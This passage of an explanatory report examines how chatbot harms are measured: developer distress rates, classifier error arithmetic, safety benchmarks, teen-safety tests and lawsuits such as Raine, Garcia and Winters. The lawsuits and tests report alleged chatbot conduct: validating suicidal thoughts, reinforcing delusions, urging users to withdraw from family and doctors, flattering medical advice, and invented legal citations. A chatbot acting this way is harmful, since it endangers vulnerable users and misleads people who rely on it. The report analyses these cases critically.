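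The researchers took about 43,000 rated conversations from each full month, so the data can show changes in the proportion of cases but not in their total number. Rated conversations also differ greatly from ordinary ones. The initial screen kept about 22% of them, compared with 7% of ordinary traffic, and the 1% peak for false beliefs is about twenty times the rate in the December sample. Measuring a trend across all users would require random samples of ordinary conversations from several periods, scored by the same classifier.

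### Logs that outsiders can study

Researchers outside the company could provide the strongest check on these results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) announced the results of a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each team chose its own questions and received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes that no AI company had previously let outsiders publish independent studies of its usage data.

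The independence was limited, since Anthropic ran and paid for the analysis and its staff reviewed every cluster before passing it on. The teams never saw the conversations, so they couldn't check whether the descriptions were accurate. The samples were also smaller than the one Sharma and colleagues used, so an event that never appeared in them could still occur at a rate of 12 per million.

According to a news item on the investment site Webull, one study found that absorption, frustration and enjoyment in Claude conversations resembled those in everyday web browsing. This is consistent with most chatbot use being unremarkable, but it doesn't confirm or contradict the disempowerment rates, because a person can enjoy a conversation that misleads them.

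Researchers who want to read whole conversations often use WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, as in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that users agreed to share these conversations, which date from April 2023 to May 2024. The models are therefore much older than current ones, and someone in serious trouble may be less likely to confide in a chatbot when strangers can read the log. The collection also has an unusually large number of requests for image-generator prompts.

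People can also donate logs from services that don't publish any. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses donated conversations from Replika and Character.AI, two companion apps that matter because users often treat the chatbot as a friend or partner. The researchers kept 145 of the 553 donated transcripts after removing those that were too short or were role-play unrelated to the user's real life. Donors chose which conversations to share and may have held back the most painful ones.

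Complete chat histories would solve more of the problems. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected them from 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, 1.24 million messages in total. For 212 of these users, they also had Google Search and YouTube histories, which give some idea of what a person was doing outside the chatbot.

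Their study was about privacy, and 34.5% of the messages contained personal information, which makes such data hard to share. But researchers could use chats collected the same way to study harm. They could follow one person's conversations from homework to a breakup and see whether the chatbot's behaviour changed, or apply the rating instructions that Sharma and colleagues published to a different company's chatbot. If they also surveyed the donors about their health, money and relationships, they could compare heavy users who came to harm with those who didn't. A thousand people might be enough to study common problems such as growing dependence, but would be far too few to study an event that happens to one user in 100,000.

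## What the rates published by developers measure

A developer has records of every conversation, so it can study events far too rare to appear in a few hundred donated logs. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of a mental health emergency or of unusual attachment to the chatbot. The table converts these rates into numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users cited that week in the news report *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*.

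| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The two suicide rates have different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some people belong in more than one row, so the total number of people is between 1.2 million and about 3 million. OpenAI calls the figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially.

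OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* reports 1.2 billion users for October 2026. At the same rates, that would mean 840,000 people in the first row and 1.8 million in each of the others. But the rates may no longer apply, because the models have changed since and newer users may differ from earlier ones.

The rates also give a rough idea of how many messages with signs of psychosis or mania these people sent. In mid-2025, 700 million weekly users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day, or about 26 each per week. If 0.07% of users sent the 0.01% of messages with such signs, they averaged about four of these messages a week. The delusional spirals in the chat logs were much longer, running to hundreds or thousands of messages.

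Some users could still be in spirals despite this average. If one in 100 of these users sent 200 such messages and the rest sent two each, the average would also be about four, and 5,600 of the 560,000 people would be in something like a spiral.

### Distress in a chat and harm from a chat

OpenAI counted people whose chats showed possible distress, whatever ChatGPT replied. A woman who writes that she plans to kill herself counts once, whether ChatGPT encourages her or gives her a helpline number that she then calls. The man who stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets isn't counted. Many people also have suicidal thoughts without using a chatbot, so the rates can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone worse.

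The rates published by developers measure exposure, a figure that studies of harmed people lack. Estimating harm from exposure would also require knowing how often ChatGPT replied badly and how often a bad reply changed the outcome.

OpenAI comes closest to the first of these when it reports that an update cut substandard replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. But its post doesn't give the starting rate. The rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the number of people who got a bad reply would differ tenfold between the two. The category is also broad, because it covers any reply that does not fully comply with the company's guidelines. A reply that omits a helpline could count the same as one that explains a method.

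The weekly rate also isn't enough to calculate a yearly one, which depends on how often the same people have such conversations. For suicidal planning, if the same people had them every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people. If each person had them in 13 weeks of the year, it would be 0.6%, or 4.8 million. Multiplying the weekly rate by 52 gives 7.8%, or 62 million, but this would be right only if a completely different group of people had them every week. OpenAI could settle this by checking how often the same accounts reappear.

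### How many of the flags are right

OpenAI also notes in a footnote that any system that looks for rare messages has to balance *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real, against *recall*, the share of real cases that it flags. A cautious classifier misses many people in crisis, and making it more sensitive finds more of them but also flags novelists, nurses and students writing about *Hamlet*.

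Because nearly all messages are harmless, even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose that 0.05% of messages really show suicidal thoughts, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. In a million messages, the results would be:

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 500 | 450 |
| All other messages | 999,500 | about 1,000 |
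| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,450 |

The classifier labels 99.9% of messages correctly, but it flags 0.145% of them, nearly three times the true rate. Only about 31% of the flags are correct.

OpenAI's own classifier can't be quite that bad if the published 0.05% is simply the share of messages it flagged, because the false alarms alone would come to 0.1%. The link between the two rates is

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

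and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

Several quite different situations would all produce a flagged rate of 0.05%.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | True rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.04% | 0.011% | 20% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.044% | 80% |
| 90% | 0 | 0.056% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.080% | 80% |

The highest of these true rates is about seven times the lowest. OpenAI's post doesn't report precision or recall, or whether the company corrected its rates for errors, so the published figure could be too high or too low.

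The rates for users are even more sensitive to false alarms, because each user sends many messages. With 26 messages a week and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about 0.26% of users would get at least one wrong flag in a week if the errors fell at random. That is more than the 0.15% OpenAI reports for explicit suicidal planning. Either the company makes fewer errors than this, or it requires more than a single flag, or the errors cluster in a few accounts. (A novelist with a suicidal narrator might set off the classifier 50 times but would still be only one user.)

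Clinicians can check precision fairly easily by reading a random sample of flagged messages. Recall is much harder to check. In the example with a million messages, the classifier misses 50 real cases, so a clinician would have to read about 20,000 unflagged messages to find one.

### Where the line is drawn

Even with a perfect classifier, a published rate would depend on how the category is defined. epocrates, a medical reference service, describes an assessment that applied two definitions of mental health use to 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations. The strict definition required a real, identifiable person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 0.21% of conversations met it. The broad definition required only mental health content, and 4.90% met it. The same classifier scored the same conversations both times, so the 23-fold difference came entirely from the definition.

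Published estimates vary even more. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that put the share of AI users who use it for mental health anywhere from 3% to 70%. Its own estimate is 27%, but it cautions that inconsistent definitions and data sources make any such figure unreliable.

Emotional attachment is probably the hardest of OpenAI's three categories to define. The company looks for signs such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. In a given week, 0.15% of users meet that definition. But in 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "emotional overreliance" a "really common thing" with young people (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*).

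Both statements could be true. Altman was talking about young people, who may differ from users as a whole, and someone can rely on a chatbot for every decision without giving up their friends. But the two statements, only one of which includes a number, would give readers opposite impressions of whether dependence on chatbots is rare or widespread.

Rates from different companies are also hard to compare. In Anthropic's study of disempowerment, about one Claude conversation in 300 (0.33%) involved a severely vulnerable user, a category that includes people with suicidal thoughts. That is roughly twice OpenAI's 0.15%. But Anthropic measured the share of conversations while OpenAI measured the share of people, and Anthropic's category is much wider, so the difference is no reason to think that Claude's users are in more distress.

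### Real traffic and deliberately hard tests

OpenAI published test scores along with the rates from real use. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company released the updated model on October 3 and compared it with the August 15 version. The table shows how often each version met the company's guidelines on more than 1,000 hard conversations per topic, next to the improvement in real use.

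| Topic | August version, hard test | October version, hard test | Fall in substandard replies, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | about 80% |

OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to draw out bad replies. This helps measure progress, since a test that every model passes can't show which model is better. The company states that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic, and the real failure rate is probably lower. Applying the 9% failure rate on suicide to 1.2 million people, which gives 108,000, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how many suicidal users ChatGPT fails each week.

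Likewise, the 73% failure rate for the August version on psychosis and mania is not the share of such conversations that ChatGPT mishandled that summer.

Human experts saw a smaller improvement than one might expect from the automated scores. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the October version with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesired replies on mental health, 52% fewer on suicide and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. Part of the difference may come from the choice of comparison model and conversations. The experts agreed only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable, so a score of 92% partly depends on whose judgment the automated grader follows.

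OpenAI estimates that its latest models at the time stayed over 95% reliable on a separate set of hard, long conversations. The chart it published for this test concerns requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm. DelusionEval later found that GPT-5.4 still produced more delusional content as conversations grew longer. A model may keep refusing to give self-harm instructions but gradually start to affirm a user's belief that they are a prophet.

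The research organisation Transluce ran a much larger outside test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model versions from eight developers and 157 invented users, many designed as difficult cases. Automated judges scored the models on 14 behaviours that clinical experts helped define. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

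Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, it might help someone write a story that seemed to be about their own suicide, or a farewell note to their family.

Transluce had better information about real use than most outsiders because OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised data on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. It used the data to make its simulations more realistic and released a dataset describing this kind of use. The percentages still come from simulated users, so they help compare models but are a poor estimate of how many real people get a harmful reply. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* reports that Moore, who led the chat-log study of delusional spirals, became convinced that simulations weren't enough and turned to real conversations to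 see how these problems develop.

Tests also tend to focus on one part of the dispute. When OpenAI introduced a broader mental health benchmark in September 2026, it noted that most earlier evaluations had focused on emergencies. A model can improve greatly on those evaluations without becoming any less flattering when it gives advice about an ordinary breakup.

### Teenagers, break reminders and parental alerts

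OpenAI published its first report on teenage users on October 7, 2026. Teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News.

An average of 15 minutes is reassuring about the typical teenager but not about the few who worry clinicians most. If the 2% refers to a single day, it could mean as many as 20,000 of every million teenage users. At three hours each, they would add 3.6 minutes to the average and account for about a quarter of all the time teenagers spent. The figures also cover only users whom OpenAI has identified as teenagers, and some teenagers have registered as adults.

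OpenAI also reports that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. The company presents this as a sign that the reminders work, but some of those conversations would have ended anyway. The reminders have little effect if 40% of similar conversations end within five minutes without one, and a large effect if only 10% do. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding reminders from a random group of users.

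On the same day, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, published a far less favourable assessment. Its staff ran more than 4,000 prompts through test accounts registered to 13- to 17-year-olds, before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) had promised stronger protections and more controls for parents.

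The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "unacceptable risk". *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and generally didn't give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. But after the launch, it failed to refer a teenager to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought it should have. The testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, and no parent account received an alert.

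In another part of the assessment, 450 prompts produced two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource. The difference between 251 and two is not a count of missed alerts, because OpenAI promises alerts only in "limited high-risk situations", a helpline number may be appropriate where an alert isn't, and one alert could reasonably cover several messages in the same conversation.

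OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours because the company checks the parent's identity. It says it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once accounts are linked. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no timely alert.

The institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and infers that the system relies on an account's history. Those accounts also had weeks to finish linking, so the result fits OpenAI's explanation too. The accounts linked for over three hours are better evidence against that explanation, but three hours may not be enough if linking takes "several" hours. A fairer test would link new accounts, confirm that the link is active, and wait a week before discussing anything sensitive.

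On missed referrals, OpenAI pointed to its larger-scale data, which showed more hotline information appearing for users under 18 during the test period. That doesn't contradict the institute's result. If ChatGPT showed a hotline in 10,000 of 12,000 conversations that needed one in July, and in 12,000 of 16,000 in September, displays would have risen by a fifth while the share of missed cases rose from 17% to 25%. OpenAI's data can show how many teenagers saw a hotline, and the institute's tests can show how often ChatGPT missed cases that experts had chosen, but neither measures how often it misses real teenagers in crisis.

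### Reviewers, bans and referrals to the police

Some developer figures come from staff who read flagged conversations and decide whether to ban an account or tell the authorities, so the figures depend heavily on how many conversations the staff can read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search through millions of messages and can't keep up.

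At 2.6 billion messages a day, a rate of 0.05% is 1.3 million messages. Someone reading one message a minute for eight hours would read 480, so reading them all would take about 2,700 people every day. Including the false alarms from the earlier example, it would take nearly 7,900. A company therefore has to let software decide which cases a person sees, and its count of confirmed cases may stay flat because reviewers can't handle any more.

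The same limitation applies to misuse reports, in which a developer describes the scams, propaganda campaigns or hacking attempts it has found and the accounts it has closed. If a company doubles its investigations team and bans twice as many accounts, misuse may have doubled, or the larger team may have found accounts that would previously have been missed. One spammer with 50 accounts can also add 50 to the number of bans.

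Referrals of suspected child sexual abuse are subject to the same problem, with a legal twist. American law requires online services to report such material when they become aware of it, but it doesn't require them to search for it. A company that scans every uploaded image may therefore report far more than one that waits for complaints, even if both have the same number of abusive users. The count depends on

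referrals = attempts × share detected × reports per detected attempt

If attempts stay at 1,000 a month and a new scanner raises detection from 10% to 60%, referrals rise from 100 to 600. This sixfold increase comes entirely from better detection, but a newspaper could report it as a rise in abuse. Similarly, if a company stopped scanning, abuse would appear to have stopped even if attempts continued at the same rate.

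Many referrals also concern attempts that the chatbot refused. These show that someone wanted to use it for abuse, which matters to the police, but the chatbot may have played no part in any damage. A random sample, like the one in Anthropic's election study, gives a better idea of how common misuse is. The rate in such a sample still depends on the company's rules, but not on how many investigators it hires.

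### Who chooses the numbers

Critics have good reason to be wary of these figures, because developers decide what to count, how to define it and when to publish. OpenAI released its distress rates in the same post that reported a large improvement in ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (July 2026) reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure is probably accurate, but it gives parents almost no information about risk, because it also counts a girl who gets help with algebra and discusses starving herself in the same week.

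Outsiders can't easily produce their own figures. Common Sense Media can create test accounts, and psychiatrists can describe their patients, but only OpenAI knows how many people had a conversation about suicide last week. Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that companies whose products it assesses provide some of its funding, though it says it has full editorial control over its findings.

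The companies also deserve credit for publishing figures that make them look bad. OpenAI voluntarily released its figure on suicidal users, which led to headlines about a million of them a week. It also volunteered an explanation of the false-positive problem, consulted more than 170 clinicians, and gave Transluce data that critics had long asked for. *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million for independent studies, and OpenAI later reported more than 1,000 applications. If journalists treat every published rate as an admission of harm, a company that looks hard for distress among its users will seem more dangerous than one that never measures it.

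A single disclosure is of limited use, however, because OpenAI warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. If the rate for suicidal planning fell from 0.15% to 0.08%, readers couldn't tell whether fewer users were in crisis, the company had narrowed its definition, or users had learned to avoid mentioning suicide because it brings up a hotline banner. Running the old classifier alongside the new one for a few months would at least show how much of the change came from the definition.

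An outside auditor could check how many flags are false alarms without publishing anyone's messages. If clinicians reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen flags and found 310 correct, the share of all flags that are correct would very likely be between 28% and 34%.

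## Which harms become lawsuits and court records

A lawsuit can describe one person's last months message by message, detail that is missing from the rates developers report across hundreds of millions of people. But it begins as one side's account, written by lawyers who want to win. An *allegation* is what a party claims, an *admission* is what the other side concedes, and a *finding* is what a judge or jury decides after weighing the evidence. Nearly everything in the public record of chatbot injury suits is still allegation.

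### The docket in late 2026

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought together twelve suits against OpenAI so that one court could manage them up to trial. OpenAI supported the move, but two sets of plaintiffs opposed it: Adam Raine's parents, and a bank acting for the estate of a woman whose son had killed her. The order also paused the cases until a permanent judge took over. The litigation was still getting organised in August, when a new judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

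| Date | Suits against OpenAI | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | 1 | ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (2025) |
| Days later | 8 | ChatGPT Is Eating the World |
| February 2026 | 12 | The coordination order |
| December 1, 2026 | 33 | The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) |

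The first two rows count product-liability suits and the last two count coordinated ones, so the trend is only approximate. The count rose from one to eight on November 6, 2025, because a group of law firms filed seven suits together that day, not because ChatGPT had become eight times as dangerous.

The 33 also leave out many other legal actions. In early November 2025 the same tracker listed five product-liability suits against Character.AI, a companion app, and Google. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its chatbot Gemini had encouraged violent delusions. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports suits by governments: Florida in June, British Columbia in September and eight more American states in October. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI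 (Rinkerman, 2026).

The first eight suits against OpenAI concern five deaths and three adults who survived what their lawyers call "AI-related delusional disorder", including Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter whose question about pi led to a theory of everything. The range of alleged harms has since widened. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers a mother's suit blaming ChatGPT's advice for her son's overdose. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) reports James Gates's allegation that ChatGPT helped his wife plan how to kill him. A study of harm to users would have missed his case because he was not the user.

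Death is far more common in these suits than in other records of harm. Five of the first eight (63%) involve a death. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 reports to a support group, in which relatives described four suicides, or about 2%. Those reports leaned towards serious harm, so the difference between lawsuits and everyday use must be even larger.

The lawyers also had a reason to make their cases sound alike, because a court coordinates suits only if they share questions of fact or law. In their memorandum they describe all five deaths in the same words, as the result of harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death". A researcher who sorted harms by this document would find delusions in all eight cases, whatever the conversations contained. (The memorandum also gives one man's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another.)

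All eight suits concern GPT-4o and harm from April 2025 or later. Suits are filed months after an injury and take years to resolve, so the cases pending in late 2026 mostly involve older models. OpenAI said the version involved in the overdose was no longer available.

Courts have decided little so far. In one defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim.

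### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They say he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in autumn 2024 and came to confide in it over the following months.

His parents allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, according to their law firm, Edelson (2026). They also allege that it described and validated the method he used (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). Levin Law, another firm that represents plaintiffs, says in *AI Suicide Lawsuits* that the chatbot mentioned suicide over 1,200 times.

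OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer. It argued that Adam had misused the product, that he had been suicidal long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

Both counts can be true. If each of 100 referrals mentioned suicide twice, they would account for 200 of the 1,200 mentions, and the case would depend on what ChatGPT wrote in the other 1,000. A reader would need the whole conversation to judge that. OpenAI said the extracts in the complaint lacked context and gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them.

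Edelson also alleges that, just before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped a rule that ChatGPT must refuse any discussion of suicide, and that it did so to maximise engagement. Dated versions of the rules can show whether and when OpenAI made the change, but showing the motive would probably take internal messages or testimony from the people who made the decision.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

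Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to a character on Character.AI, an app where users talk with fictional personas. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. The family alleges that the chatbot drew him into a manipulative relationship and told him to "come home" in his last moments. Garcia's lawyers describe the suit as the first in the United States over a death linked to an AI company's chatbot.

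The defendants argued, among other things, that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that ground and let most of the claims continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. The ruling mattered to later plaintiffs, but the judge did not decide whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

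No such finding is likely now, because the parties reached a confidential settlement in January 2026, as AI CERTs reports. Character.AI and Google settled with several other families at about the same time. A settlement isn't an admission, because companies settle to avoid the expense and bad publicity of a trial as well as when they expect to lose. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered most.

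### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, then a pastor in Florida, spent months consulting ChatGPT about symptoms that included dizziness and unstable blood pressure (Quartz, 2026). He alleges that it told him to rest at home in a recliner and said that only another eight to ten episodes would justify seeing a professional. FindLaw quotes a reply from the complaint in which ChatGPT called this "recliner-based micro-recovery" and told him it was "exactly what's buying your future".

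Winters then had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung, and nearly died. He says his serious symptoms had lasted six weeks. One of his doctors allegedly blamed the long rest for the clot, so by the complaint's account, the advice could have hurt him both by delaying treatment and by keeping him still.

Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing him, adds in its press release *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that ChatGPT appealed to his faith and encouraged him to withdraw from friends, family and doctors. Winters says he lost his ministry and his home. He sued in July 2026 on eight grounds, including negligence and violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

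OpenAI's spokesperson replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it in place of medical care, according to a CBS News report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026). This reply is about how people should use the product and leaves open what ChatGPT wrote to Winters.

This case fits two of the three views. It began with a question about dizziness, which would not have marked him as a user in crisis, since health questions are among the most common things people ask a chatbot. But he also kept asking for months and allegedly grew isolated and reliant on the answers, much as people do in delusional spirals.

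The advice led to a lawsuit because the outcome was nearly fatal. Suppose 1,000 people describe such symptoms to a chatbot, one of them has a dangerous clot, and the chatbot tells them all to rest. The other 999 get the same bad advice, feel better after a while and have nothing to sue over. Most of them weren't harmed, so they don't belong in a count of harms. But anyone who used the one lawsuit to estimate how often chatbots give this advice would get a number 1,000 times too low.

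### How an injury becomes a complaint

A lawsuit requires an injury that the law compensates. Death, hospital treatment and lost earnings qualify, but slightly worse judgment or a friendship that weakened after a chatbot took the user's side generally does not.

A lawsuit also needs evidence of the conversation. ChatGPT keeps a history by default, but users delete chats, and a family may be unable to unlock the phone. Even when the chats are accessible, someone has to look for them. Adam Raine's father found the conversations while searching his son's phone for an explanation. Families search like that after a death but not after a disappointing exam result, and someone who lost money on a chatbot's tip may not want to reread the exchange.

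Then a lawyer has to take the case. Injury lawyers in America usually work for a share of the winnings and bear the costs themselves, so they need

expected damages > cost of the case / (chance of winning × lawyer's share)

If a case costs a lawyer $500,000, has a 20% chance of winning and would pay the lawyer one-third of the damages, the damages would have to exceed $7.5 million for the lawyer to expect a profit. These figures are invented, but the real costs are high. The lawyers in the coordinated cases expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses for the first eight suits alone.

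Coordination lowers the threshold for bringing a case, to about $227,000 each if 33 cases split that $500,000 evenly. Less grave cases then become worth bringing, provided they resemble the existing ones closely enough to use the same evidence. A case over a new kind of harm has to cover the cost of its own evidence. This may partly explain why suits over suicide and delusion have multiplied, and it would cause lawsuits to cluster around similar harms even if harms in the world were more varied.

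Very few lawyers do this work, so the cases they choose to pursue have a large effect on the number of lawsuits. The law firm Edelson says it represents "dozens of families" in cases against AI companies. Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before adding four more in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

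A lawsuit is usually worth bringing only if the defendant can pay. OpenAI and Google can, but a person harmed by a freely downloadable model they run at home may have nobody worth suing. The number of lawsuits against each company is therefore a poor guide to whose chatbot is safest.

Finally, lawyers need a causal story that a jury can follow. A message sent minutes before a death provides one, whether or not it contributed to the death, while a student whose writing got a little worse after a year of chatbot help can't point to any one message.

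Modest differences at each step add up to an enormous difference overall, because the probabilities multiply. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Teenager's suicide | $600 lost on bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation survives | 60% | 60% |
| Someone links it to the injury | 50% | 10% |
| That person approaches a lawyer | 20% | 1% |
| The lawyer files a suit | 50% | 0.1% |
| All four | 3% | about 1 in 1.7 million |

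With these figures, a suicide is 50,000 times as likely to reach a court as a $600 loss. A thousand suicides would lead to 30 suits, while 1.7 million people would each have to lose $600 to produce one.

### Suits without an injured plaintiff

Government suits avoid several of these filters. The eight states that sued in October mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers about how safe ChatGPT is, a claim that doesn't require them to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death. They lead with grave harms, and *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of giving dangerous medical advice and exposing vulnerable users to harmful conversations. But Bernard and Hendrix also found poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking among the harms alleged.

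Those last two would almost never support a private suit, which suggests that the rules of litigation partly explain their absence from private suits. That doesn't show they are common, since an attorney general needs only a few examples and has a political interest in choosing alarming ones. OpenAI responded that it has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect.

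Government complaints may also contain claims about exposure. Florida's attorney general alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. OpenAI's published usage data can't confirm or refute this because it leaves out minors.

Class actions are the other way to bring small losses to court, since they combine thousands of claims too small to pursue alone. One of the October suits is a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. A class action fits that claim because the company presumably treated the children in much the same way. A judge may decide that claims over bad advice have too little in common for a class action, because each user asked something different, got a different answer and did something different with it.

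### Evidence that courts can demand

Researchers depend on what developers and users are willing to share, including the logs that harmed users volunteered for the studies of delusional spirals, but a court can order a company to hand over evidence. During discovery, each side must produce relevant documents, and lawyers question witnesses under oath. In a chatbot case, this evidence could include the user's full history, the safety tests the company ran before release, warnings from its staff, and what its classifiers flagged at the time.

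Only a company's internal records could show what the company knew while a conversation was going on. A transcript may show that a user mentioned suicide, but not whether software flagged the message, whether anyone read the flag, or what they decided.

OpenAI has already made one such admission, in public and before any trial. Edelson represents plaintiffs in suits over a mass shooting. By Edelson's account, the company has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised. The admission doesn't settle whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI did nothing when the shooter opened a second account and continued the same conversations.

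Courts can also obtain ordinary conversations. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs. The publishers wanted to look for copied articles, but such a sample could also supply the comparison group missing from studies of harmed users. In an injury case, lawyers could ask how often ChatGPT gave similar answers to people who came to no harm. A high number would help the plaintiffs show a defect, but it could also help the company argue that such answers are usually harmless.

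Much of this evidence may never become public. Judges often let companies mark documents as confidential during discovery, and the lawyers in the coordinated cases expect "complex protective orders". If a case settles, the documents usually stay in the parties' files. AI CERTs describes the discovery in the Garcia case as extensive, but the case settled, so no jury will see the results.

Settlement also affects which cases end in a verdict. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984, in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, that both sides tend to settle when they agree on who would win, so trials come mostly from the uncertain cases. If so, future verdicts will be a poor guide to the cases that settle. A company that settled its 20 worst cases and won ten of the 13 it took to trial would have a winning trial record that didn't reflect those 20.

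Arbitration keeps other disputes out of court by sending them to a private decision-maker, usually with no public file. In 2025 OpenAI's terms for American users required arbitration for most disputes and barred class actions, unless the user opted out soon after signing up. Relatives suing over a death can argue that they never accepted those terms, and a minor can often cancel a contract. A company may also decide not to insist on arbitration when a tragedy is already in the news. None of this helps an adult who lost $600, so arbitration probably hides more everyday harm than grave harm.

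### Invented citations

Invented sources are one everyday chatbot error that does appear in court records in large numbers, because lawyers sometimes copy them into filings without checking. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

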